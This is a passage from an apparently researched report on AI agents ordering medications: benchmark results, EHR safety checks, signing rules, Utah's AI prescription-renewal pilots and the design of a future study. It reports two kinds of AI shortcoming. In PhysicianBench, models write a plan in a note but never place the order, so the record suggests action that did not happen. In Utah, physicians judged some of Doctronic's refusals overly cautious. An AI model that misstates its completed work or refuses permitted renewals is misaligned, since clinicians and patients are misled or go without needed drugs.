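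The physician found three duplicates:

- MIRA ordered the anti-nausea drug ondansetron twice.
- It started warfarin and enoxaparin together for a clot in the lungs. This is standard treatment, because warfarin takes several days to work, but MIRA didn't say when to stop the enoxaparin.
- It ordered a single dose of intravenous insulin, with sugar, for a diabetic patient who already used insulin. The patient's potassium was dangerously high, and the extra insulin was meant to lower it.

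The physician considered all three prescriptions clinically reasonable but thought the instructions should have been clearer.

MIRA was less reliable at choosing treatments than at filling in fields. Ferber and colleagues compared its drug orders with clinical guidelines, using only cases that both MIRA and the board-certified physicians had diagnosed correctly. On average, MIRA followed 81% of the recommendations relevant to a patient, and the physicians followed 46%. For antibiotics alone, the published counts give 79% for MIRA and 62% for the physicians. MIRA's lowest antibiotic score was 55%, for appendicitis, where the physicians scored 13%. For an inflamed gallbladder, the physicians scored 82% and MIRA 71%, but chance could explain that difference.

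Departing from a guideline isn't always a mistake, because the best antibiotic depends partly on local bacterial resistance. MIRA, unlike Google's AMIE, could not look up guidelines while it worked.

Most of MIRA's advantage over the physicians in following guidelines came from painkillers. In 191 of 495 treatment decisions, MIRA followed the guideline and the board-certified physicians did not. The reverse was true in 34. Painkillers account for 99 of the 157-decision difference. MIRA plans treatment under instructions to cover painkillers, antibiotics and supportive care for each diagnosis, which work like a basic order set. The published description of the physicians' screen includes no such reminder, but a hospital order set might well have provided one.

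### What the referees objected to

The *Peer Review File*, in which Nature published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, shows that the medication results changed a great deal before publication. In the first version, the agent, then called AIDOC, listed 94.6% of the drugs patients took at home, while the physicians listed 5.1%.

One referee pointed out that many physicians had written "continue home meds", a normal instruction in an emergency department, and that the scoring counted this as listing no drugs. The agent had been instructed to list every drug. The referee concluded that the gap measured "compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence".

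The researchers replied that they had asked the physicians to list the drugs, but they accepted the criticism and gave full credit for the shorthand. Even with that credit, in the published version the board-certified physicians listed 12.5% of home medications and the mixed group of junior and senior physicians 18.1%, compared with 95.2% for MIRA. The scoring rule therefore did not explain most of the physicians' missing drugs. Kather attributes the gap to emergency physicians dealing with the urgent problem first and often leaving the full list to colleagues on the ward. The supplement says the result should not be taken as proof that AI is clinically superior.

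A complete medication list is still valuable because interaction and duplicate alerts depend on it, but the simulated patient made compiling one unusually easy. In one case MIRA recorded all 26 of a patient's drugs because the language model playing the patient had the whole list in its instructions. Few real patients could recite 26 drugs in an emergency department. Kather cites a study of hospital admissions in which compiling the best possible list took a median of 24 minutes.

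The same referee noted that none of the main results covered drug interactions or kidney dosing. In response, the researchers added the 56-patient review, which is the study's main evidence on prescribing safety. A second referee then said that testing on about 56 cases was limited for an autonomous agent. In the next round of review, this referee credited the researchers with extending the safety evaluation to the full cohort, but the six-part screen in the published paper still covers only 56 patients.

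Several other objections led to changes:

- GPT-4o had graded much of the work of an agent that also ran on GPT-4o. The researchers had a physician recheck samples of the grading. The physician agreed with 94.5% of the guideline ratings, and there was no sign that the grader favoured MIRA.
- The original comparison group consisted of six physicians, four of them still in training. The researchers added the four board-certified physicians.
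- GPT-4o might have seen the patient records during its training, since registered researchers can download them. The paper now says that its results may be an upper bound.

The researchers resisted some of the criticism about realism. When the agent ordered a test that the real patient never had, the simulation returned "N/A". A referee suggested having a clinician act as the record system and introduce delays, shortages and plausible results. The researchers replied that invented results could mislead the agent and that the experiment would be a separate study.

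The simulated patient was tested more thoroughly. It gave consistent answers to 99.4% of reworded questions and never revealed the diagnosis early. This makes the simulation a more trustworthy test, but real patients forget things and contradict themselves.

A third referee praised confining a model to a set list of drugs or tests, because this reduces the risk of invented entries and is likely to make AI safer. That is a good argument for the laboratory tool, but MIRA's drug tool has no such list.

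### MedAgentBench and its three drug orders

MedAgentBench, published in 2025, was an early test of agents in a simulated EHR. It has 300 tasks written by physicians, such as finding a laboratory result or placing an order, and uses the records of 100 patients. The agent can call nine FHIR functions and has up to eight rounds to finish each task. The best of the first models tested completed about 70% of the tasks.

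This score barely measures how well agents order drugs. Only three of the 300 tasks require a drug order, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tests whether language models can grade an agent's orders. An agent that never ordered a drug could still score 99%. The benchmark's drug tasks also cover only magnesium or potassium replacement, and the study had to add 15 new ones to have enough medication errors to examine.

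The MedAgentBench server acknowledges an order but doesn't save it. Fixed rules then check the request's contents. An agent that looked for its order afterwards wouldn't find it, and a second order couldn't conflict with the first. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can write a correct request, but not whether it can maintain a patient's drug list.

### PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) sets agents much longer tasks. It adapts 100 real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for written advice, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them. The agent has to search the patient's record, work out what to do, place any orders and write a note, which takes an average of 27 tool calls.

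The server saves each order, so a grading program can check the record. For example, it might look for a MedicationRequest for a high-intensity statin (a cholesterol drug) at a dose in the correct range. Language models grade the reasoning and notes that a program can't easily check.

The researchers ran 12 models three times on every task.

| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
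|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |

The other six models completed between 5.3% and 17.0% of the tasks in one attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher.

The 46.3% success rate counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, so it doesn't mean that more than half of the drug orders were wrong. Tasks have an average of 6.7 checkpoints, and an agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each one would complete only about 46% of the tasks. Many checkpoints also have nothing to do with drugs.

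The consistency figures are more worrying for clinical use. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts for only 28% of the tasks, so a hospital couldn't assume that an agent that handled a case correctly once would do so again.

For GPT-5.5, 42.5% of failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, 28.1% documentation, 19.4% actions such as orders and referrals, and 10.0% finding data. Actions made up between 14% and 21% of failures for every model, strong or weak. These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't measure how often orders were wrong.

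Liu and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed on an action, it had usually described the right action in its note but never created the order. Existing safety checks are poorly suited to this error because, without an order, no alert appears and the pharmacist has nothing to verify. A colleague who reads the note may also assume that the drug is on its way. When a model gives advice in prose, the clinician at least knows that someone still has to enter the order.

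The two models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, their reasoning left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the record. In one case it stated that a patient wasn't taking an acid-reducing drug, although the record listed pantoprazole. An agent that acted on this error might order a second drug of the same kind, which a duplicate alert could catch.

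MIRA's accuracy of 97.6% is compatible with GPT-5.5's 46.3% because MIRA's figure is the share of prescriptions with the right number in one field, while GPT-5.5's is the share of long tasks with no failure at any checkpoint. MIRA's cases were also easier in one respect, because physicians had removed those without enough information for a diagnosis.

Some tests of agents on patient records don't involve placing orders. Liu and colleagues mention FHIR-AgentBench, which has 2,931 questions about patient data, and AgentEHR, which covers diagnosis and treatment planning.

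### What the simulated records leave out

The three environments reproduce the order form better than anything that happens after it.

| Part of a hospital system | MIRA | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded order fields | Yes, with closed lists for route and unit of time | Yes | Yes |
| Order saved in the record | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pre-filled doses and order sets | None described | None described | None described |
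| Formulary | None described; the model can write any drug name | None described | None described |
| Alerts | None described; proposed as a later addition | None described | None described |
| Pharmacist | None described; a physician rated some orders afterwards | None described; rules grade the request | None described; programs and language models grade the result |

These results are therefore good evidence that an agent can draft a mostly correct order, but a poor guide to how many errors would reach patients in a working hospital. The missing checks could make an agent look worse or better than it would be in practice.

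The agents may look worse than they would in practice because the researchers counted errors that a hospital might have stopped. A form with required fields would have rejected MIRA's incomplete entries, and one that offered only suitable routes for each drug would have prevented some of the 15 wrong routes. A dose limit might have caught some of the wrong doses. To make the task harder, Ferber and colleagues also left out prepared groups of blood tests, so MIRA had to choose each test separately.

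However, the agents never had to deal with a refused order, as can happen when a drug isn't on the formulary or an antibiotic needs a specialist's approval. In a hospital, such a refusal might stall a task that an agent completed in the simulation.

In a hospital, MIRA's three duplicates could all have triggered a duplicate or interaction warning, but the right response would have depended on the order. The second ondansetron order should have been cancelled. The warfarin and enoxaparin should have gone ahead with a stop date added. Cancelling the insulin could have been dangerous, because the patient's high potassium needed urgent treatment. Always obeying the alerts would have been wrong in two of the three cases, and always overriding them would have left the repeated ondansetron order in place. The study doesn't show how MIRA would have responded to such alerts.

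Kather suggests adding a timeout that blocks repeated orders and a second agent that checks orders against official drug information. A timeout would be a simple way to stop the extra ondansetron, but it would need an exception for cases like the insulin, where a second order for a similar drug is deliberate.

The simulations also end too early to test monitoring. MIRA's cases finish when the patient is admitted, and the test results come from the first 24 hours. Nobody gives the drugs, so the patient's kidney function doesn't change in response. An agent that correctly ordered enoxaparin on the first day but never returned to stop it would get the same score as one that did stop it.

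## Which checks does an AI-drafted order meet in practice, and who signs it?

AI tools in US hospitals and clinics now draft medication orders from the conversation between doctor and patient, and a clinician normally signs them. A draft that the clinician opens in the order form should trigger the usual alerts, but an order that software sends straight into the record may not. Utah has gone further than other states by letting AI systems renew prescriptions. At first, a physician approves each renewal before it is issued. If the early results are good enough, physicians review renewals only after they are issued.

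### Drafting orders from a conversation

In February 2026 Oracle Health, a large EHR company, extended its Clinical AI Agent from writing visit notes to drafting orders for tests, scans, referrals and prescriptions. The agent listens during the appointment. According to *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* in Becker's Hospital Review, it also draws on the patient's earlier orders, the physician's saved favourites and the organization's ordering preferences. The physician reviews and approves the drafts.

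When a clinician mentions a drug, Oracle Health's AI agent also infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026). The draft order can therefore include choices that nobody stated aloud. Suppose a doctor whose saved favourite for lisinopril is 10 mg a day tells a patient, "I'll start you on lisinopril for your blood pressure." The draft will probably be for 10 mg, even if the patient takes a diuretic and should start at 5 mg. Both doses are ordinary, so a dose alert is unlikely to appear.

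Epic, Oracle's main competitor, has a similar feature called AI Charting. Epic says the feature drafts the note and "queues up orders based on the conversation". Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* says its suggestions are also based on laboratory results, guidelines and insurers' rules on advance approval. Epic's announcement doesn't describe the signing step, but a queued order normally waits for a clinician's signature.

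Epic also plans software that does more than draft. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* describes Agent Factory, a platform on which hospitals can build agents that act across several tasks. By October 2026, Epic was exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). An agent that handled a check-up for high blood pressure would often need to renew or change a drug, so Epic and its customers would have to decide who signs the order.

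Outside assistants are also gaining access to Epic:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare has an Epic integration, which hospital technology chiefs discuss in Bruce (2026), in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*.
- Epic plans to connect its software with outside AI agents in 2027. Which tasks those agents will be able to perform is still a subject of debate, according to Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*.
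- OpenAI and several health companies are testing agents that operate the screens of an EHR as a person would. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, names referrals and insurers' advance approvals as uses, not drug orders.

### Why the route into the record matters

An order can enter the record through the order form or through a data connection such as FHIR. Hospitals built most of their alerts into the form, where they appear when someone selects a drug or signs. Software that uses a data connection does neither, so its orders don't trigger those alerts.

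| Route | Which alerts run | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician opens the AI draft in the order form and signs it | The usual ones | The clinician |
| An agent operates the order screens | The usual ones | The agent |
| Software saves a draft through a data connection, and a clinician signs it later | The usual ones, at signing | The clinician |
| Software submits an active order through a data connection | Only those the EHR runs at submission | The agent, or nobody |

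Each MedicationRequest in FHIR has a status, such as "draft" for an order that isn't ready to act on or "active" for one that is. A hospital can limit outside software to creating drafts, which keeps the clinician and the alerts in the process.

The last route is the riskiest. FHIR lets the receiving system refuse an order that breaks its rules and send back an explanation, but doesn't require it to look for drug interactions. A system could accept an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because its code and dose are valid, without warning that it interacts with the warfarin the patient already takes. In a hospital, the pharmacist would still have to verify the order.

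### How CDS Hooks works

CDS Hooks is a standard for calling decision support at particular moments in a clinician's work. HL7, the organization behind FHIR, publishes it. A "hook" is one of those moments. Two of them matter most for drug orders, "order-select" and "order-sign". For the warfarin patient, the process would go like this:

1. The doctor selects trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and the EHR sends an order-select request to a decision-support service. The request identifies the patient and includes the unsigned orders. It can also include other data the service needs, such as the patient's current drugs.
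2. The service finds the interaction with warfarin and returns a "card". This contains a short message, its source and a level of urgency, and sometimes an alternative that the doctor can accept with a click.
3. The EHR displays the card, and the doctor changes the order or continues.
4. When the doctor is about to sign, the EHR can send an order-sign request with all the unsigned orders, including any the doctor has added since.

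The service can also receive a report of whether the doctor accepted the advice, and the reason for any override.

CDS Hooks doesn't guarantee that an order gets checked. The EHR controls when to call the decision-support service, how prominently to display the card it returns and whether to block the signature. If an agent submits an order in the background, no doctor selects or signs anything, so the hooks don't run unless the EHR's developer has also set them to run on submission.

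A developer could have the agent call the service directly before submitting an order, but the agent would then receive the warning and could dismiss it. Many hospitals also run their main drug alerts inside the EHR, with their own settings, so an outside service may not apply the same rules. It is safer for the EHR to run its own checks on every order, whatever its source, and to send serious warnings to a person.

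### Who may sign

Federal rules for US hospitals require the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to date, time and authenticate every order. State law and hospital policy determine who counts as a practitioner. The main exception is for standing orders and protocols, which let nurses act before a doctor has seen the patient, for example by giving a flu vaccine. The hospital's medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve these in advance, and a practitioner still authenticates the order afterwards.

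The rules are stricter for prescriptions of controlled substances such as oxycodone. The Drug Enforcement Administration requires prescribers to prove their identity before they receive electronic signing credentials. They then sign each prescription with any two of a password, a physical device and a biometric such as a fingerprint. Someone else may prepare the prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it, and prescribers may not share their credentials. An AI system could therefore draft an oxycodone prescription, but a doctor would break the rules by giving it a password and device to sign with.

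Outside hospitals, state law determines who may prescribe. States license people, so an AI system that authorized a prescription by itself would ordinarily be practising without a licence. Utah's pilot programmes need special agreements for this reason.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software, but not who signs an order. By law, decision-support software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without FDA review as a result.

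The new guidance is also more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This could matter for drafted orders, which usually propose one drug at one dose. But the exemption depends on a professional who can review the recommendation, so an agent that submits orders without such a professional would have difficulty qualifying.

The European Union is stricter. Its medical device regulation generally puts software that provides information for treatment decisions in a class that an outside body must assess before sale, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The European Commission proposed loosening this rule in December 2025.

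### How a renewal works in Utah

Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, signed an agreement with Utah in October 2025. Utah's AI office can arrange for regulators to suspend a rule for one company for a limited time. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promised not to take action over AI-authorized prescription renewals for 12 months if Doctronic kept to the terms. The pilot became public in January 2026.

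The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a dose. The agreement sets out these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or prescription label.
2. The software matches the name and looks up the prescription in the Surescripts network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
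3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. It either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacy receives an approved renewal with a label saying that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

These steps resemble the checks in a hospital, but they depend much more on the patient's account. The AI also checks its own decision for interactions. If the patient forgets to mention a drug that isn't in the Surescripts data, the AI will miss it both when it decides and when it checks.

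### Permitted and excluded drugs

The agreement covers about 190 common drugs, including birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

The list doesn't remove every serious risk. It originally included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and still included the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban when the state reviewed it in May 2026. It also included nitroglycerin and sildenafil, which together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Each can be suitable for some patients, so a list of permitted drugs can't prevent this combination. The AI or the pharmacist has to notice that the patient takes both.

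That review, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's medical record before renewing a drug. Surescripts data show which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but not falling blood pressure, new kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video visit.

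Its main reason was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is not convincing, because the list contains metformin and levothyroxine, and the memorandum itself mentions kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the benefits of having the record. It also proposes that patients on another listed drug, the diuretic chlorthalidone, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

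The office also proposed requiring patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel to answer questions about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations before each refill. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need a visit with a physician at about 90 days and current laboratory results. The office proposed banning autonomous renewal of short, tapering courses of steroids.

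Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, are no longer on Doctronic's list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's summary of contract changes doesn't include the new rules for anticoagulants, so it is unclear whether they took effect.

### Physician review at each stage

Under the original agreement, physicians had to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after the pharmacy received it. They would then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a separate quarterly analysis of cases the AI had referred to physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, which conflicts with the agreement.

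The state later tightened the first step. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. Previously, 250 renewals of mostly low-risk drugs could have qualified the whole list. The test is still small, because the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2% even if none of the 250 renewals caused any.

A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, but the physician may not have seen it. From the second phase, a renewal can go to the pharmacy under a protocol that physicians set for the AI, and the pharmacist is then the first person to look at it. The agreement protects the named physician from state discipline for relying on the AI, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

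It doesn't protect anyone from being sued. But Doctronic's terms of service claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice waiver and not to apply the cap to renewals. The office now prohibits companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is still unsettled how courts would divide responsibility.

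### Results from the first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI did not approve the other 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the rest overly cautious.

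The AI approved 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician questioned between six and seven of those approvals, and about two remained in doubt after the second review. Of the 28 requests the AI didn't approve, about nine could have gone ahead.

The 97% figure makes the AI look better than a balanced second review would. Second physicians saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so they could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. They might have objected to some that the first physician approved. In a fairer comparison from a state presentation, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other (State of Utah). But agreement doesn't prove safety, because the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and the physician could both approve the wrong renewal.

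The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published risk scale to analyse the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system fail found possible weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users.

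Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would help patients whom the AI had refused unnecessarily, but it could also let through more unsafe renewals. The results from the first five months wouldn't apply to the retuned system.

### The 2026 expansion

Utah has since approved more companies, and some may do more than renew prescriptions.

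| Pilot | What the AI may do | Drugs | Physician review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew prescriptions | About 190 common drugs | All before dispensing, then all afterwards, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renew prescriptions | Psychiatric drugs, but no controlled drugs or antipsychotics | First 250 before dispensing, next 1,000 afterwards, then monthly samples |
| August AI | Renew prescriptions | Its own approved list | All before dispensing until it meets its benchmarks |
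| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and start treatment | Creams and gels such as tretinoin | Two physicians before dispensing, then weekly reviews afterwards, then at least 10% a month |

A fifth company, Expect Fitness, offers physical therapy, not drugs. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined Utah's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

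Under Legion's agreement, physicians and the AI must agree more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians as a measure but sets no minimum. Doctronic's published rates of 91% and 97% would both fall below Legion's first threshold if the two companies count agreement the same way. Legion's AI must also hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

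Nolla's pilot is the bigger step because its AI chooses a new treatment. The state limits the risk by allowing only drugs for the skin and excluding children and patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or are breastfeeding. To move beyond review before dispensing, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event would return the system to full physician review.

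The companies want to expand AI prescribing. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI could soon prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections. Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but warns that approval of one use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI.

### Access and evidence

Supporters mainly argue that patients go without drugs because prescriptions are difficult to renew. Doctronic's proposal reports that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, according to the memorandum, whereas an AI renewal could take minutes.

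Both documents also cite the harm from patients not taking their medicines, which the memorandum puts at 125,000 US deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion a year. These figures overstate what the pilots could achieve because they include people who stop a drug over side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and even that share includes patients who can't afford the drug. The state's early update had no robust evidence of benefit, since the state planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

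A better argument is that requiring a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a higher standard than ordinary renewals. Doctors often approve refill requests in batches without much review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. But the memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and old laboratory results and missed changes matter most in long-term treatment.

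Doctors' groups object to both the process and the evidence. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, and complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust doses and check for side effects, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

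The American College of Physicians (2026) objected more specifically in June that agreement between the AI and physicians can't by itself establish safety. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems or wrongly refuses drugs, and it opposes autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

The state's answer to the licensing board was reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't cover the period after physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. Safety then depends heavily on whether the AI refers the right cases. Goodman and Morgan doubt that current systems do this well. They compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student arrives at the office.

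### Proposals for pharmacist governance

Some pharmacists want authority over the AI system as well as individual orders. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) proposes matching the level of review to the risk. An AI system could summarise a drug history or point out a missing blood test with relatively light controls. Starting a drug, changing a dose, choosing an antibiotic, substituting one drug for another or stopping treatment would need approval from both a pharmacist and a prescriber.

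Under their proposal, the AI would list the patient data it used and any important information that was missing. The hospital would record the software version and the AI's original recommendation, keeping the recommendation separate from the approved order. Existing committees, such as the one that maintains the formulary, could set the rules, and pharmacists could suspend a system that proved unsafe.

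The separate record would be particularly useful because a hospital that keeps only the signed order can't tell whether a wrong dose came from the AI or the clinician, or how many of the AI's errors clinicians corrected.

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework prospectively, and they warn that it could overload pharmacists, who would have to check AI recommendations on top of their existing work. If a hospital required two approvals without hiring more staff, each review might be more hurried than a single review would have been.

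The framework also doesn't fit renewals neatly. It would bar AI from independently starting, stopping or substantially changing anticoagulants, and a renewal does none of these. But refusing to renew apixaban could interrupt treatment and leave the patient at risk of a stroke. In Utah, Doctronic's AI refers such cases to a physician, which protects the patient only if the physician responds before the tablets run out.

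## What study would show that ordering inside the system is safer than free text?

The most direct study would give one model the same cases twice, once to answer in prose and once to order through a hospital's system, and compare the errors that would reach patients. Researchers have tested free-text advice and ordering agents with different models, cases and scoring, so comparing those results can't show which is safer. The study would need thousands of orders because dangerous errors are rare. It would also need graders who can find errors equally well in both formats.

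### Three different comparisons

People who call ordering inside the system "safer" may have any of three comparisons in mind.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prose or order system | How the model's decision enters the record | Model, cases and instructions |
| Model or clinician | Who writes the order | Order system and cases |
| With or without one check | One alert, limit or reviewer | Everything else |

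The MIRA study compared an agent with physicians, so it can't show whether MIRA would have done worse in prose.

In a study led by Mount Sinai in New York, researchers gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions with and without a brief safety reminder, according to *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026). The reminder reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The experiment didn't measure injuries or how often such choices occur in a working hospital. But because a brief instruction can change the error rate substantially, ordering could look safer simply because the ordering version of a model got more safety instructions than the free-text version.

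Researchers also have to separate the model from the software around it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested three models in one agent framework, MIRA-v2, on 546 cases. The agents requested between 35.7% and 43.9% of the blood tests in the patients' actual records. The framework was the same, so the range reflects the models. Another system, Decision2Care, requested 49.7% overall but only 16.6% for appendicitis, compared with 40.1% for the best MIRA-v2 version. A study with many appendicitis cases could therefore have reversed their ranking. These figures cover tests, not drugs, and a test in the record wasn't necessarily the right one.

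### One model, four conditions

Researchers could compare free text with the order system by running the same model version in four conditions, with the same patient data and clinical instructions.

| Condition | What the model writes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | A recommendation in ordinary text | A clinician enters it in a plain order form and signs |
| Fields only | Entries in the same plain form | A clinician reviews and signs |
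| Full order entry | Entries in the hospital's usual form, with its formulary, pre-filled doses, order sets and alerts | A clinician reviews and signs |
| Full order entry plus pharmacist | The same as in full order entry | A clinician signs, then a pharmacist verifies |

Comparing prose with fields alone shows the effect of the format and the retyping. Comparing fields alone with full order entry shows the combined effect of the formulary, defaults and alerts, and the last condition shows what the pharmacist adds.

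The clinician in the prose condition has to use the plain form. If the clinician used the usual form, alerts would check the prose orders but not the fields-only orders, and prose could look safer for that reason alone. In a real hospital, however, a clinician would copy the advice into the usual form and a pharmacist would check the result, so researchers could add this as a fifth condition. Comparing it with full order entry plus pharmacist would answer the hospital's practical question, and the other conditions would help explain the answer.

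A clinician signs the orders in every condition of the study, because otherwise a person would read the free-text orders but not the ones entered in the system. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision support" for a system that gives recommendations, and supervised agent for one that drafts an order and queues it for signature. They argue that tests of supervised agents should also cover whether the agent uses tools safely and whether people can audit its actions. An agent that submits orders without a signature would need a separate study.

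With full order entry, the alerts could go to the model first. It would revise the draft or give a reason for overriding the alert, and the clinician would then see the alert, the reason and the draft. The researchers need to save the first draft to distinguish errors the model avoided from errors the alerts caught.

Each attempt should start with a fresh copy of the patient's record, as in PhysicianBench, because an order left over from an earlier attempt could trigger a false duplicate alert. The model should also attempt each case several times, because with only one attempt, luck could make two identical conditions look different. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed 46% of PhysicianBench tasks on an average attempt, but an estimated 57% at least once in three attempts.

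Clinicians and pharmacists would remember a case they had already seen, so each person should see a given case in only one condition, as in the Shanghai study by Liu and colleagues. Researchers could rotate the four conditions among clinicians.

The cases should include some patients who need no drug, some whose correct order triggers a misleading alert and some who need a drug that isn't on the formulary. Without them, an agent that always orders something and obeys every alert could score well.

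### What to count

Researchers should count errors when the model proposes an order, when the clinician signs it, after the pharmacist verifies it and when a dose reaches the patient. Suppose the model makes 60 errors in 1,000 free-text recommendations. Clinicians correct 25 of them but introduce 10 while typing the orders, so they sign 45 wrong orders. When the model fills in only the order-entry fields, it makes 50 errors and clinicians correct 5, which also leaves 45. The fields would look safer than free text in a study that counted only proposals, but no different in one that counted only signed orders.

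No patient receives a dose in a simulation. Nurses can work from the released orders and say which doses they would give, but the resulting count only estimates how many doses would reach patients.

The researchers also have to weigh errors by potential harm. Clinicians who don't know which condition produced an order could grade each error, using tiers based on the NCC MERP scale. Combining the tiers into one score is risky because the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose one condition produces 30 minor errors and 1 serious error, and another produces 5 minor and 3 serious. If a serious error counts as much as 10 minor ones, the scores are 40 and 35, and the second condition looks safer. If it counts as much as 100, the scores are 130 and 305, and the first looks much safer. The researchers should fix the weights in advance and publish the number of errors in each tier.

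A count of wrong orders leaves out several other effects:

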